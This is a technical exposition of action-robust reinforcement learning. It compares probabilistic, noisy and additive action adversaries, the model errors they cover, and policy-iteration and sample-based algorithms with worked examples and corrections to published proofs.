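The additive bound ε applies to each motor separately, so the adversary may perturb all of them by the full amount at once. Nie and colleagues scale every action to the range from −1 to 1 and set ε between 0.15 and 0.3, depending on the task. For the simulated hopper, ε is 0.2, which lets the adversary change each motor command by up to a tenth of its full range in either direction.

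As in the NR-MDP, the adversary sees the state but not the action the agent draws. Nie and colleagues compute the worst case by averaging over the agent's possible actions and then choosing the δ that minimises this average, so the same δ applies to every action the agent might draw. They also note that if the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the perturbations and its reward is the negative of the agent's average reward.

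With α = ε = 0.1, the mixture and the additive form give the following ranges for the executed action. The last column applies if the motor cuts off any command beyond its limits.

| Agent's action | Mixture | Additive | Additive with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1 |

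The two forms agree when the agent's action is 0. As the action grows, the mixture range shifts towards the middle, while the additive range stays centred on the agent's action, so no single conversion between α and ε works for every action. Against a deterministic policy, an additive adversary with ε = 2α can do everything a mixture adversary can, since the mixture never moves an action by more than 2α. When the agent's action is 0, the additive adversary can move the command twice as far as the mixture adversary can.

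The mixture stays within the action set by construction, even at the limits. The definition of the AA-MDP bounds δ but not a + δ, so an agent that chooses 1 may end up with a command of 1.1, and the result depends on the environment. If the motor clips the command to 1, the outer half of the adversary's range has no effect, and an agent at the limit is easier to protect than one in the middle. By choosing 1, the agent can then guarantee at least 0.9 of full torque, compared with 0.8 under the mixture. This could matter in a task such as jumping, where the best policy may need nearly all the available torque.

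The additive form also harms clean performance less in the earlier example with a target of 0.5. The agent centres the range of possible executed actions on the target by choosing 0.5, so it executes exactly 0.5 when the adversary is gone. But it can still learn to cancel a constant perturbation. If δ were always −0.1, the agent would choose 0.6 and overshoot by 0.1 without the adversary.

The agent still needs to randomise when the adversary adds a perturbation. Suppose the reward is the square of the executed action, ε = 0.1, and the motor clips actions to the range from −1 to 1. An agent that always plays 1 gets 0.81, because the adversary lowers the action to 0.9. If the agent tosses a coin between −1 and 1, a perturbation of −0.1 lowers the reward only when the coin lands on 1, because clipping cancels the perturbation at −1. The average reward is then (0.81 + 1)/2 = 0.905. A perturbation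 of 0.1 gives the same average, and a smaller one does less damage, so tossing the coin guarantees an average of at least 0.905.

Actions can also be disturbed in ways that neither form covers. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) multiplies the action by a perturbation that stays fixed for a whole episode, to represent an actuator that is worn or responds too strongly or too weakly. This leaves an action of 0 unchanged, whereas both adversaries above can change it. The method does not cover saturation, the cut-off at a motor's limits, or delays between the command and its effect.

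## Which model errors an action adversary covers

A policy trained against an action adversary is meant to cope with a world that differs from its simulator, but whether it does depends on which differences the adversary can imitate. Tessler and colleagues identify these differences for the PR-MDP by showing that it is a robust MDP whose uncertainty set follows from the original MDP and the strength α.

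To construct the set, take any adversary policy π̄ and average the rewards and transitions over its actions:

r^π̄(s) = Σ_b π̄(b | s) r(s, b)

P^π̄(s′ | s) = Σ_b π̄(b | s) P(s′ | s, b).

Mixing these into the original model gives a new model with

rewards (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r^π̄(s)

transitions (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P^π̄(s′ | s).

When the agent follows its policy π in the new model with no adversary, its action probabilities sum to one, so averaging over its actions gives exactly the rewards and transitions that the joint policy produces in the original MDP. The agent therefore has the same value in both problems. Since this holds for every π and π̄, finding the worst adversary is equivalent to finding the worst of these models. The set of models is rectangular because the adversary chooses separately in each state, and convex because it may randomise.

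The designer doesn't have to list any models, but using this set assumes that the simulator is wrong only in ways that a different action would have produced. If every action has the same effect in some state, the set contains only the original model there. For example, a car sliding on ice with locked wheels moves the same way wherever the driver steers. The set therefore includes no errors in the simulator's prediction of the slide, although the simulator may be least accurate there.

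The NR-MDP is also a robust MDP. In each of its models, the transition probabilities are P(s′ | s, (1 − α)a + αb), averaged over b if the adversary randomises, and the rewards change in the same way.

### One choice for both reward and transition

The equivalence holds only if the reward and the transition come from the same adversary policy. Tessler and colleagues write the uncertainty set as two sets, one of transitions and one of rewards, and minimise over both. Read literally, this lets the adversary combine the reward of one action with the transition of another. However, their proof starts from a game in which a single action b determines both.

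Suppose an agent can either wait or grab. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a discounted value of 10, while grabbing gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state with a value of 0. An adversary that controls the action would grab, for a total of 5. If it could choose the reward and the transition separately, it would combine the reward of waiting with the transition of grabbing, for a total of 0.

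With α = 0.1, the agent waits, and the state is worth

one choice: 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 5 = 9.5

separate choices: 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9.

This difference can change what the agent does earlier. If the agent can enter a state that is worth 9.3 regardless of the actions taken there, it should decline in the PR-MDP but would accept under the looser set. The two versions agree if the reward depends only on the state, and they are close if the action affects the reward only through a small penalty for effort.

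*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining a model as a pair of a cost function and a transition function, and the uncertainty set as a set of such pairs. This set need not split into a set of costs and a set of transitions, and the PR-MDP's set generally doesn't. This does not make the PR-MDP hard to solve, because its rewards and transitions are tied together only within each state. But the paper proves that when the possible costs in different states depend on each other, finding an approximately optimal policy can be NP-hard, even if nature can choose the transitions separately for every state and action.

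### Distance from the agent's policy

Liu and colleagues describe the PR-MDP's uncertainty set as a set of policies rather than models. It contains every joint policy that an adversary can produce from the agent's policy π. They compare it with the total-variation ball of radius α, which contains every policy within total-variation distance α of π. In a given state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Since the adversary can change only a share α of the probability, the PR-MDP's set always lies inside the ball.

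The ball can be larger than the set of policies the PR-MDP adversary can produce if the agent randomises. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and α = 0.1. In the PR-MDP, the adversary can move either action's probability to anywhere from 45% to 55%, because half of the steps it takes over would have had that action anyway. The ball allows 40% to 60%. But if the agent always chooses the same action, the two sets coincide. Every policy in the ball then gives the agent's action a probability of at least 90%, and the adversary can distribute the remaining 10% however it likes.

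Replacing the PR-MDP's set with the ball therefore does not change the best policy. The ball can only lower a policy's worst-case value, and it does not change the value of a deterministic policy. Some deterministic policy is optimal in the PR-MDP, so it is also optimal against the ball, with the same value.

Total variation is a poor measure for the NR-MDP, however, because it ignores how similar two actions are. If a motor always executes 0.49 when the agent chooses 0.5, the executed policy is at distance 1 from the agent's policy, the largest distance possible. An NR-MDP covers this error with an α below 0.01, while a total variation ball large enough to cover it would include every policy.

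### Contamination of the next state

Another approach is to let nature choose the next state directly. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the R-contamination set, which contains all transitions of the form

(1 − R) P(· | s, a) + R q, where q is any distribution over states.

R corresponds to α. With R = α, the set contains all the transitions of the PR-MDP and usually many more, because q need not result from any action. In a driving task, for example, q could take a car from being parked to crashing on the motorway in one step.

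*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the set for random perturbations, adversarial attacks and outliers in the data, and notes that it keeps the analysis simple. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses it, on the grounds that the true uncertainty set is rarely known in practice.

The simplicity comes at a price. With rewards in place of Wang and Zou's costs, the backup is

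Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ [ (1 − R) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + R min_x v(x) ],

where the minimum runs over all states x. The last term is the same for every state and action, so the agent cannot reduce the danger by behaving differently. Dropping this constant leaves the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP with the discount factor γ(1 − R). The robust agent therefore chooses the same actions as an ordinary agent that cares less about the future. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.891, and a reward 20 steps away counts for about 10% of its face value instead of 82%.

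The earlier example of the narrow and wide routes shows how this differs from the PR-MDP. Treat the fall from the narrow route as a state worth −50, and let nature move the robot there from either route with probability 0.1. The routes are then worth

narrow: 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4

wide: 0.9 · 8 − 0.1 · 50 = 2.2.

The agent takes the narrow route, since a fall is equally likely on both routes. In the PR-MDP, the agent took the wide route, which was worth 7.8 because no action there could make the robot fall.

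*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes an "adjacent" version of the set that limits nature to states neighbouring the current one. The agent then has a reason to stay away from dangerous places again. The PR-MDP's adversary is still more limited, because it can choose an action but not which of that action's outcomes occurs. Suppose the most dangerous action available causes a crash 1% of the time. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of a crash by at most 0.1 percentage points, while nature can raise it by up to 10 percentage points if the crash counts as a neighbouring state.

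Wang and Zou also show that the contamination set lies inside the total-variation ball of radius R around the original transitions. They wrongly conclude that the ball is less conservative. The ball contains every model in the contamination set, so its worst case is at least as bad.

### Heavier and lighter bodies

Simulators often get a robot's mass wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a heavier robot is like one with an adversary pushing against it, and they associate the NR-MDP with robots that are heavier or lighter than expected. The calculation below tests this idea on a simple case. It follows from the definition of the NR-MDP and is not in their paper.

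Consider a body of mass 1 that slides without friction. The agent drives it with a force a between −1 and 1, and the reward depends only on the body's position and speed. The acceleration equals the force. If the body is really 10% heavier, the acceleration is a/1.1, or about 0.909a. To imitate the extra mass, the adversary has to find an action b such that

(1 − α)a + αb = a/1.1.

This is hardest at full force. With a = 1, the adversary's best effort is b = −1, which brings the executed force down to 1 − 2α. It therefore needs

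α ≥ (1 − 1/1.1)/2 ≈ 0.0455,

so an α of about 0.046 covers the heavier body. Gentler commands need no more than this, because the required change shrinks with a. For a body k times as heavy, the condition is α ≥ (1 − 1/k)/2. With α = 0.1 the NR-MDP covers up to 25% of extra mass, and covering a body of twice the mass takes α = 0.25. The same reasoning applies to weak motors. A motor that delivers only 90% of the commanded force needs α = 0.05.

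An action adversary covers the heavier body if a deterministic policy earns at least its worst-case value on that body. The guarantee doesn't extend to randomised policies, because at the smallest sufficient α the adversary has to respond to every action a with −a, which it can't do without seeing which action the agent has drawn.

A lighter body is different. If the body is 10% lighter than expected, a force of 1 accelerates it as much as a force of 1.11 would accelerate the original. But the mixture never exceeds the limit of 1, so no α covers the lighter body at full force. Smaller forces leave the adversary some room to push in the same direction as the agent, though it soon runs out:

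| Agent's force | α needed for a body 10% heavier | α needed for a body 10% lighter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.046 | none |

At α = 1 the adversary has complete control, so the NR-MDP offers no useful protection against a lighter body if the policy relies on strong forces. Such a policy may overshoot because the real body responds more sharply than the simulated one. The additive form covers the lighter body with ε = 0.112, but only if the simulator accepts forces above 1. If the simulator clips them to 1, the adversary cannot reproduce the lighter body's response to full force.

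The PR-MDP doesn't cover even the heavier body. A heavier body responds weakly at every step, whereas the PR-MDP executes the agent's full force with probability 1 − α, so the adversary can match the average force but not the steady weak response. PR-MDP training may still make a policy better at handling changes in mass, which the 2019 experiments tested, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't imply that it will.

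### What lies outside the set

The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the field by whether the adversary controls the transition probabilities, external forces, the agent's actions or its observations. An adversary that controls only the actions cannot reproduce everything the other adversaries can.

Action adversaries most clearly fail to cover forces on parts of the robot that the motors do not drive directly. For example, a cart may balance a pole using a motor that moves only the cart. A gust against the pole accelerates the cart and the pole in a combination that no motor command can produce, so neither the NR-MDP nor the PR-MDP can reproduce the resulting motion.

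Even a force along the motor's own direction can lie outside the set. Suppose that a steady headwind pushes the sliding body backwards with a force of 0.1. The NR-MDP adversary can also push backwards at every step, but its maximum push depends on the agent's action. An α of 0.05 is enough to cover the wind when the agent pushes forward at full force, but α has to be 0.1 if the agent applies no force and 0.2 if it pushes backwards at half force. When the agent pushes backwards at full force, the total is −1.1, which no action produces, so no α covers the wind.

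The PR-MDP covers persistent errors less well. A separate random draw at each step determines whether the adversary acts, so with α = 0.1 it controls 20 steps in a row with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. Training therefore gives almost no weight to a motor that fails completely for 20 steps, even if the failure would be disastrous.

The NR-MDP covers some delays. When the motor executes the previous command instead of the current one, the error is small if the commands change slowly. With α = 0.1 and a current command of 0.5, the adversary can imitate any previous command from 0.35 to 0.55. If the agent switches from full reverse to full forward, imitating the delay requires α = 1.

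Sensor errors are different because the agent in an action-robust MDP always sees the true state. A false reading makes it choose the action meant for another state. An adversary with complete control could do the same harm by choosing that action. But a small sensor error can lead to a completely different action, and no small α allows for that. The agent also has no reason to learn the natural defence of comparing the latest reading with earlier ones, because in training the current state always contains everything it needs.

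### A recent criticism and its test

Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Taming the Adversary* that action-robust methods work against some kinds of action uncertainty but are less suited to persistent external disturbances. Their method trains a second network, the adversary, to push on the robot's body. The objective is the ratio of the agent's cost to the size of the pushes, so the adversary gains little from pushing as hard as it can.

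A later version of the paper compares this method with action-robust training on two simulated tasks, in which a cart balances either a single pole or a two-link pole. The agents all use DDPG, a standard algorithm for training deterministic policy networks, and both action-robust versions have α = 0.1. After training, Lee and Lee removed the adversaries and tested the policies with a constant sideways force on the pole and, separately, with changed masses. The results for the single pole are average costs over 20 training runs, so lower is better:

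| Training method | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomly varied masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Force adversary without the ratio | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Force adversary with the ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |
| PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

Both action-robust agents did worse than the ordinary one under the constant force, which is consistent with the criticism. But they were also much worse with no disturbance, so the force cannot be the whole explanation. The force raised the NR-MDP agent's cost by 26.5, slightly less than the ordinary agent's 28.2. The results varied a lot between runs. For the ratio method, the standard deviation under the force was 22.84, and its differences from the best competing methods on this task were not statistically significant.

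The ratio method did much better on the two-link pole. Under a constant force of 4, it let the pole fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods in the main comparison. But the PR-MDP agent had the lowest cost in one of the nine combinations of masses, where the lower link had half its normal mass and the upper link had twice its normal mass. Its cost there was 1.65, significantly lower than the ratio method's 6.17.

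The choice of disturbance favours the force adversaries, because in training they pushed the same part of the pole that the test pushed, whereas the action adversaries could only change the command to the cart's motor. The test therefore supports the claim that action-robust training does not necessarily help against a disturbance outside its uncertainty set. It provides little evidence about persistent errors inside the set, such as a motor that is always 10% too weak. The test also used only one value of α, so it doesn't show whether a weaker adversary would have done less harm to clean performance.

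Tessler and colleagues concede that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst-case perturbation. They defend it as simple and effective in their experiments, and stress that the designer only has to supply α, whereas other robust methods need a distribution over models or perturbations. They add that α could vary from state to state. This defence is most convincing for motor errors, because an engineer who knows how much force a motor may lose can calculate a suitable α for the NR-MDP. A state-dependent α could also give the adversary more power where the motors are least reliable. But neither option helps with a gust against the pole. For that, the designer needs a simulator that can apply the force directly or an uncertainty set that includes its effects.

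## Policy iteration when the model is known

A designer who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can solve a PR-MDP by applying its backup repeatedly until the values converge. Tessler and colleagues mention this option but focus on policy iteration, which keeps an explicit policy for each player and improves the two in turn. They chose it because the neural-network methods in their experiments have the same structure.

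For a single agent, policy iteration computes the value of the current policy, then switches in every state to the action with the highest Q under that value. *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (Bhandari and Russo, 2020) gives a short proof that every round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration (PR-PI) extends the method to two players. It starts from any adversary policy π̄₀ and repeats two steps.

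First, the adversary stays fixed while the agent finds its best policy against it:

π_k = argmax_π v^{π_mix}, where π_mix combines π with π̄_k.

A fixed adversary is just part of the environment, as in the random-replacement problem of Shani and colleagues, so this is an ordinary MDP and any solver will do. Let v_k be the resulting value and Q_k the Q-function computed from it. The adversary then switches, in every state, to the action with the lowest Q:

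π̄_{k+1}(s) = argmin_b Q_k(s, b) = argmin_b [ r(s, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b) v_k(s′) ].

This greedy update uses one-step lookahead and values later states as if both players kept their policies from round k. The algorithm stops when the policies no longer change.

In the two-route example with α = 0.1, suppose the adversary starts out harmless. It takes the narrow route and goes forward on both routes, as an ordinary agent would. PR-PI then runs as follows:

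| Round | Adversary's route | Adversary's move on either route | Value of narrow route | Value of wide route | Agent's route | Value of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | narrow | forward | 10 | 8 | narrow | 10 |
| 1 | wide | sideways | 4 | 7.8 | wide | 7.8 |
| 2 | narrow | sideways | 4 | 7.8 | wide | 7.42 |

After round 0, the adversary learns to go sideways on both routes. It also switches to the wide route, because that route was worth only 8 under the old values. But the narrow route is worth only 4 once the adversary goes sideways, so its choice of route is already wrong in round 1. The next update corrects the choice and lowers the start's value to its robust value of 7.42, and a further update changes nothing.

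The values fall because v_k is the agent's return against the current adversary, not the worst one. In round 0 it is 10, but the worst adversary would hold the same policy to 4, so a designer who stops early gets an overoptimistic number. Tessler and colleagues note that the players can swap roles without losing the convergence guarantee. In that version, the adversary solves its MDP in full and the agent takes the greedy step, so each round's value is what the agent's current policy can guarantee. If the agent's initial policy is to take the narrow route and go forward, the value of the start state rises from 4 to 7.42 after one update.

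### Why the adversary's update is not a game

In a general two-player game, the greedy update has to account for the agent's reply. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) describes the Hoffman-Karp algorithm for this case. For every state, the algorithm computes the Q-value of each pair of actions, solves the resulting table as a one-step game with simultaneous moves, and gives one player its equilibrium strategy. It then solves the MDP that the other player faces against that strategy.

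In a PR-MDP, each table entry is the sum of two terms, one for each player's action, so the adversary can ignore the agent's reply and search a single list of actions for the lowest Q_k.

A PR-MDP is in fact equivalent to a game in which the players never act at the same time. Make two copies of every state, one where the agent acts and one where the adversary acts, and let chance pick between them with probabilities 1 − α and α. This is a turn-based game of the type that Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) study in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, and PR-PI becomes their strategy iteration algorithm. They prove that it finds an exact solution in a number of rounds of order

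(m / (1 − γ)) · log(n / (1 − γ)),

for n states and m actions in total. For a fixed γ, the number of rounds therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of actions. The bound says little when γ is very close to 1, and Hansen and colleagues note that the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds if γ is not fixed in advance. It also requires finitely many actions, so it does not cover continuous torques.

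### Partial updates

Soft PR-PI moves the adversary only part of the way at each update. The agent still solves its MDP in full, but the adversary now uses the gradient of the value, which measures how fast the value changes with each of the adversary's action probabilities. Simply moving against the gradient could make some probabilities negative or stop them from adding up to one. A Frank-Wolfe step avoids this. It finds the valid policy π̄′ that has the lowest inner product with the gradient and moves a fraction η of the way towards it:

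π̄_{k+1} = (1 − η) π̄_k + η π̄′.

The result is always a valid policy because it is a mixture of two valid policies.

Tessler and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that π̄′ is the same greedy policy that PR-PI uses. This follows from the form of the gradient. If d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, then

∂v / ∂π̄(b | s) = α d(s) Q_k(s, b).

The inner product with a candidate policy π̄′ is therefore

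Σ_s α d(s) Σ_b π̄′(b | s) Q_k(s, b).

Each state contributes its own term, and the factor α d(s) does not affect which action has the lowest Q. The minimum is therefore reached by putting all the probability on that action, as the greedy update does. With η = 1, Soft PR-PI is the same as PR-PI. Bhandari and Russo make the corresponding argument for a single agent, and *A Boosting Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same link to the Frank-Wolfe method in ordinary MDPs and estimates the gradient from samples.

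The equivalence needs d(s) to be positive everywhere, which holds if the gradient is computed with every state as a possible start. Otherwise the equivalence can fail. In round 0 of the example, both players take the narrow route. If episodes can begin only at the start state, d(s) = 0 on the wide route, so the gradient there is zero and the adversary has no reason to switch from forward to sideways.

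### How fast the values converge

Theorem 3 states that each round of Soft PR-PI shrinks the largest error in the value by at least the factor

1 − η + γη.

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.99 at η = 1 and 0.999 at η = 0.1. Halving the error bound therefore takes about 69 rounds at η = 1 and about 693 at η = 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and the two-route example needed only two updates. With η = ½, the value of its start state falls from 10 to 7.86, then 7.67, then 7.56, and approaches 7.42 without reaching it.

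The proof compares two backups. Let B be the PR-MDP backup from before, in which the adversary minimises, and let B_k be the same backup with the adversary fixed at π̄_k. Since v_k is the agent's best value against π̄_k, it satisfies B_k v_k = v_k. The new adversary is a mixture of the old one and the greedy one, so

B_{k+1} v_k = (1 − η) v_k + η B v_k.

The right-hand side is at most v_k, because a minimum over actions cannot exceed an average over them. Applying B_{k+1} again can only lower the values further, and repeated application leads to v_{k+1}. This gives

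v_{k+1} ≤ (1 − η) v_k + η B v_k.

The values also never fall below the solution v⋆, because no adversary can hold a best-responding agent below it. Subtracting v⋆ = B v⋆ from both sides gives

0 ≤ v_{k+1} − v⋆ ≤ (1 − η)(v_k − v⋆) + η (B v_k − B v⋆).

B shrinks the largest difference between two value functions by at least the factor γ, which gives the theorem. One line of the published proof has v_k where it should have v⋆ − v_k, but the result is still correct.

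### Tolerance of errors

If every calculation is exact, the guarantee is best at η = 1. Bhandari and Russo likewise note that single-agent methods converge fastest with large steps when the gradient is exact. They add that small steps may be critical in practice for controlling approximation errors.

Tessler and colleagues expected soft updates to tolerate errors better because conservative policy iteration, a similar single-agent method, does. In this method, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, the agent moves its policy a small fraction of the way towards an approximately greedy one. Approximate Q-values tend to be accurate only in states the agent has visited, so a complete change of policy can take it to states where its estimates are poor. A small change keeps it mostly in familiar states.

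Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, shows that the performance guarantee of the conservative method can be arbitrarily better than that of ordinary approximate policy iteration, but the conservative method needs more iterations. If each greedy step has an error of size e, the number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/e² for the conservative method and log(1/e) for the ordinary one. For e = 0.01 these are 10,000 and about 5, leaving out factors that depend on γ. Scherrer also describes a method that gets a guarantee similar to the conservative one without taking small steps, in about as many iterations as the ordinary method. It stores every policy it has found and plays them in sequence.

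It is unclear whether the advantage carries over to Soft PR-PI. The adversary changes gradually, but the agent solves its whole problem again each round and may change completely. The two-route example shows this with η = 0.1. Let p be the probability that the adversary goes sideways when it has control. The routes are then worth

narrow: 10 − 6p

wide: 8 − 0.2p.

The agent switches to the wide route once p exceeds 2/5.8, or about 34.5%. The fifth update raises p from 34.4% to 41.0%, so a change of less than seven percentage points in the adversary moves the agent from always taking the narrow route to always taking the wide one. The agent may then be in states where it has hardly any data, which small steps were supposed to prevent. Tessler and colleagues point out this difference and leave the error analysis to future work.

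### Minimax updates in the NR-MDP

The agent's half of the algorithm carries over to the NR-MDP unchanged, since a fixed adversary still leaves an ordinary MDP. The adversary's half does not. Its greedy update becomes

min_π̄ max_π E[ Q_k(s, (1 − α)a + αb) ], with a drawn from π and b from π̄.

The best b depends on the agent's reply, so each state requires solving a small game, as in the Hoffman-Karp algorithm. Tessler and colleagues note that policy iteration with this minimax step converges at the same rate γ per round.

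The NR-MDP update takes considerably more computation than the PR-MDP update. Suppose a robot has three motors and the designer approximates each motor's range by ten torques, which gives 1,000 joint actions. In each state, the PR-MDP update searches 1,000 Q-values. The NR-MDP update solves a game with a million-entry table in each state, and the adversary's solution may be random.

Policy iteration can fail to find the value of the game if the adversary only minimises against the agent's current policy, as the single-state example with a squared reward shows. Let α = 0.1 and suppose the adversary starts at −1. The agent's best reply is −1, which gives an executed action of −1 and a reward of 1. The adversary, holding the agent's action fixed, switches to 1 to lower the reward to 0.64. The agent then switches to 1 and gets a reward of 1 again. The two policies alternate forever, and v_k stays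 at 1 although the value of the game is 0.81. A minimax update avoids the cycle because it takes the agent's reply into account, so the adversary chooses 0 immediately.

Smaller steps dampen the cycle but don't solve the problem. With η = 0.1, the adversary gradually becomes a nearly even mixture of −1 and 1, and the agent's value against it settles between 0.82 and 0.84. But the agent's best reply in each round is still a single extreme action, which guarantees only 0.64, so the agent never plays the coin toss that guarantees 0.81.

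The Frank-Wolfe step has the same weakness. Its gradient measures the effect of changing the adversary while the agent stays fixed, so it leads to the best reply to the current agent rather than the solution to the minimax problem. Proposition 2 therefore has no counterpart for the NR-MDP, and Tessler and colleagues call their use of the soft scheme there a heuristic. Even for the PR-MDP, their theorem assumes exact calculations, so it does not cover the neural-network versions.

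### Policy iteration without an adversary policy

Finding the worst adversary for a given agent means solving a second reinforcement-learning problem, which needs extra samples and computation. Nie and colleagues' Optimal Adversary-aware Policy Iteration (OA-PI) searches for the worst perturbation inside the agent's own backup, so it needs no adversary policy. The method is for the AA-MDP, where the executed action is a + δ and no component of δ exceeds ε in size.

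To evaluate a fixed policy π, OA-PI repeatedly replaces its estimate of Q with

(T^π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_s′[ min_δ E_a′[ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ] ],

where a′ is drawn from π in the next state s′. The minimum lies outside the average over a′ because the adversary does not see the agent's draw. For a deterministic policy, the inner average disappears.

The first theorem states that this operator shrinks the largest difference between two Q-functions to at most γ times its original size. If two Q-functions differ by at most c everywhere, their averages over a′ differ by at most c for every δ, and so do the minimums over δ. Discounting then reduces the difference to at most γc. Repeating the backup therefore converges to a single solution, the Q-function of π against its worst adversary. The appendix omits the discount factors when it expands this solution into a sum of rewards, but the argument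 is sound for both random and deterministic policies. It requires Q to be defined for every perturbed action, including those outside the original range, unless the environment clips them.

After evaluation, the policy improves. In each state, the new policy π′ maximises the worst case over a single step:

π′(· | s) = argmax_π′ min_δ E_a[ Q(s, a + δ) ], with a drawn from π′.

The old policy is one of the candidates, so the new policy π′ does at least as well for one step against the worst δ. Applying this argument at each later step shows that π′ does at least as well over the whole future. The proof also covers stochastic policies. OA-PI has the same order of play as PR-PI with the roles swapped, so each evaluation gives the value the current policy can guarantee, and this value never falls from one round to the next.

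However, the main text defines the improvement step differently from the proof. It averages Q over starting states before taking the minimum, so the same δ applies in every state. Improving a policy this way can make it worse. Suppose an episode lasts one step and begins in either of two equally likely states. In both, the agent can choose a safe action worth 4.5 under any perturbation, or a sensitive action worth between 4 and 6. In one state, the sensitive action is worth 4 after a push to the left and 6 after a push to the right. In the other, these values are reversed. Pushing in the same direction in both states leaves the average at 5, so the averaged rule prefers the sensitive action. But the real adversary can choose a direction for each state, so it always lowers the reward to 4, which is less than the safe action's 4.5. The improvement theorem holds only when the minimum is taken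 separately in each state.

The last theorem, that OA-PI converges to an optimal policy, has a weaker proof. Nie and colleagues argue that the values never fall, and that a policy which no longer changes satisfies the Bellman equation for the best policy. At this point they write the best value as a maximum over a single action,

max_a min_δ Q(s, a + δ),

which covers deterministic policies only. They then exchange the maximum and the minimum without justification. The order matters, as in the earlier example with the reward −x²: for ε = 0.1, the original order gives −0.01 and the exchanged order gives 0. The proof also shows only that a stopping point would be optimal, not that the algorithm reaches or approaches one.

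The argument behind Theorem 3 can repair most of this. Let V_k be the worst-case value of the policy in round k, and let B now be the backup with max over policies and min over δ in the original order. If OA-PI evaluates each policy in full and improves it separately in every state, then V_{k+1} is at least B V_k. Comparing this with the optimal value V⋆ = B V⋆ gives

0 ≤ V⋆ − V_{k+1} ≤ B V⋆ − B V_k,

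so the largest error shrinks by at least the factor γ per round. No exchange of maximum and minimum is necessary.

This repaired result holds for random or deterministic policies, but V⋆ is the best value within the class the algorithm searches. In the earlier example with a squared reward, ε = 0.1 and a motor that clips at its limits, a search over deterministic policies finds one that guarantees 0.81 per step. Choosing between the two extreme actions by coin toss guarantees 0.905, but OA-PI can find this policy only if its improvement step considers random policies. The step must then solve a small game in every state, so a minimax problem remains even though OA-PI drops the adversary's policy. With deterministic policies, the step is simpler but must still find the worst δ for each action it considers.

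The printed algorithm also differs from the theorems by applying the evaluation backup only once per round. If the improvement step works state by state, the algorithm still converges at the rate γ. From the second round on, the backup uses a policy that is already the best response to the current Q, so each round applies the optimal backup. But Q is no longer the exact worst-case value of the current policy, and the guarantee that each round produces a policy at least as good as the last no longer applies.

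## Learning from samples with guarantees

Policy iteration requires a known model. Without one, an agent has to estimate the rewards and transitions from experience, so it must decide which actions to try. It can concentrate on actions that look good in an ordinary MDP, but the value of a state in a PR-MDP also depends on the worst action, so the agent has to find that action too. On the narrow route of the earlier example, an agent that always goes forward never discovers that a sideways step gives a reward of −50, so it keeps choosing that route.

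The robust Q-learning of Klima and colleagues eventually finds the right values, but comes without a bound on how long this takes. Liu and colleagues designed Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC) to provide such a bound. They consider a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps that all begin in the same state. Each step gives an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and H. The rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so the algorithm keeps separate estimates for each step.

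The learner trains in an environment without an adversary and simulates one by executing an adversarial action with probability α (Liu and colleagues write ρ).

### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

For every step, state and action, ARRLC keeps an upper estimate Q̄ of the robust value and a lower estimate Q̲. They start at the largest possible return from that step on and at 0. In each state, the agent's action a⁺ is the one with the highest Q̄, and the adversary's action b⁻ is the one with the lowest Q̲. After each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes

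Q̄(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̄(s′) + θ(s, a)

Q̲(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̲(s′) − θ(s, a).

Here r̂ and P̂ are the observed average reward and transition frequencies, and θ is a margin for error that shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. The algorithm cuts off both estimates at the smallest and largest possible returns. The values of the state are then

V̄(s) = (1 − α) Q̄(s, a⁺) + α Q̄(s, b⁻)

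V̲(s) = (1 − α) Q̲(s, a⁺) + α Q̲(s, b⁻).

An action the learner has rarely tried has a high upper estimate and a low lower estimate of its value. Both players therefore tend to choose it, the agent because it might be excellent and the adversary because it might be terrible.

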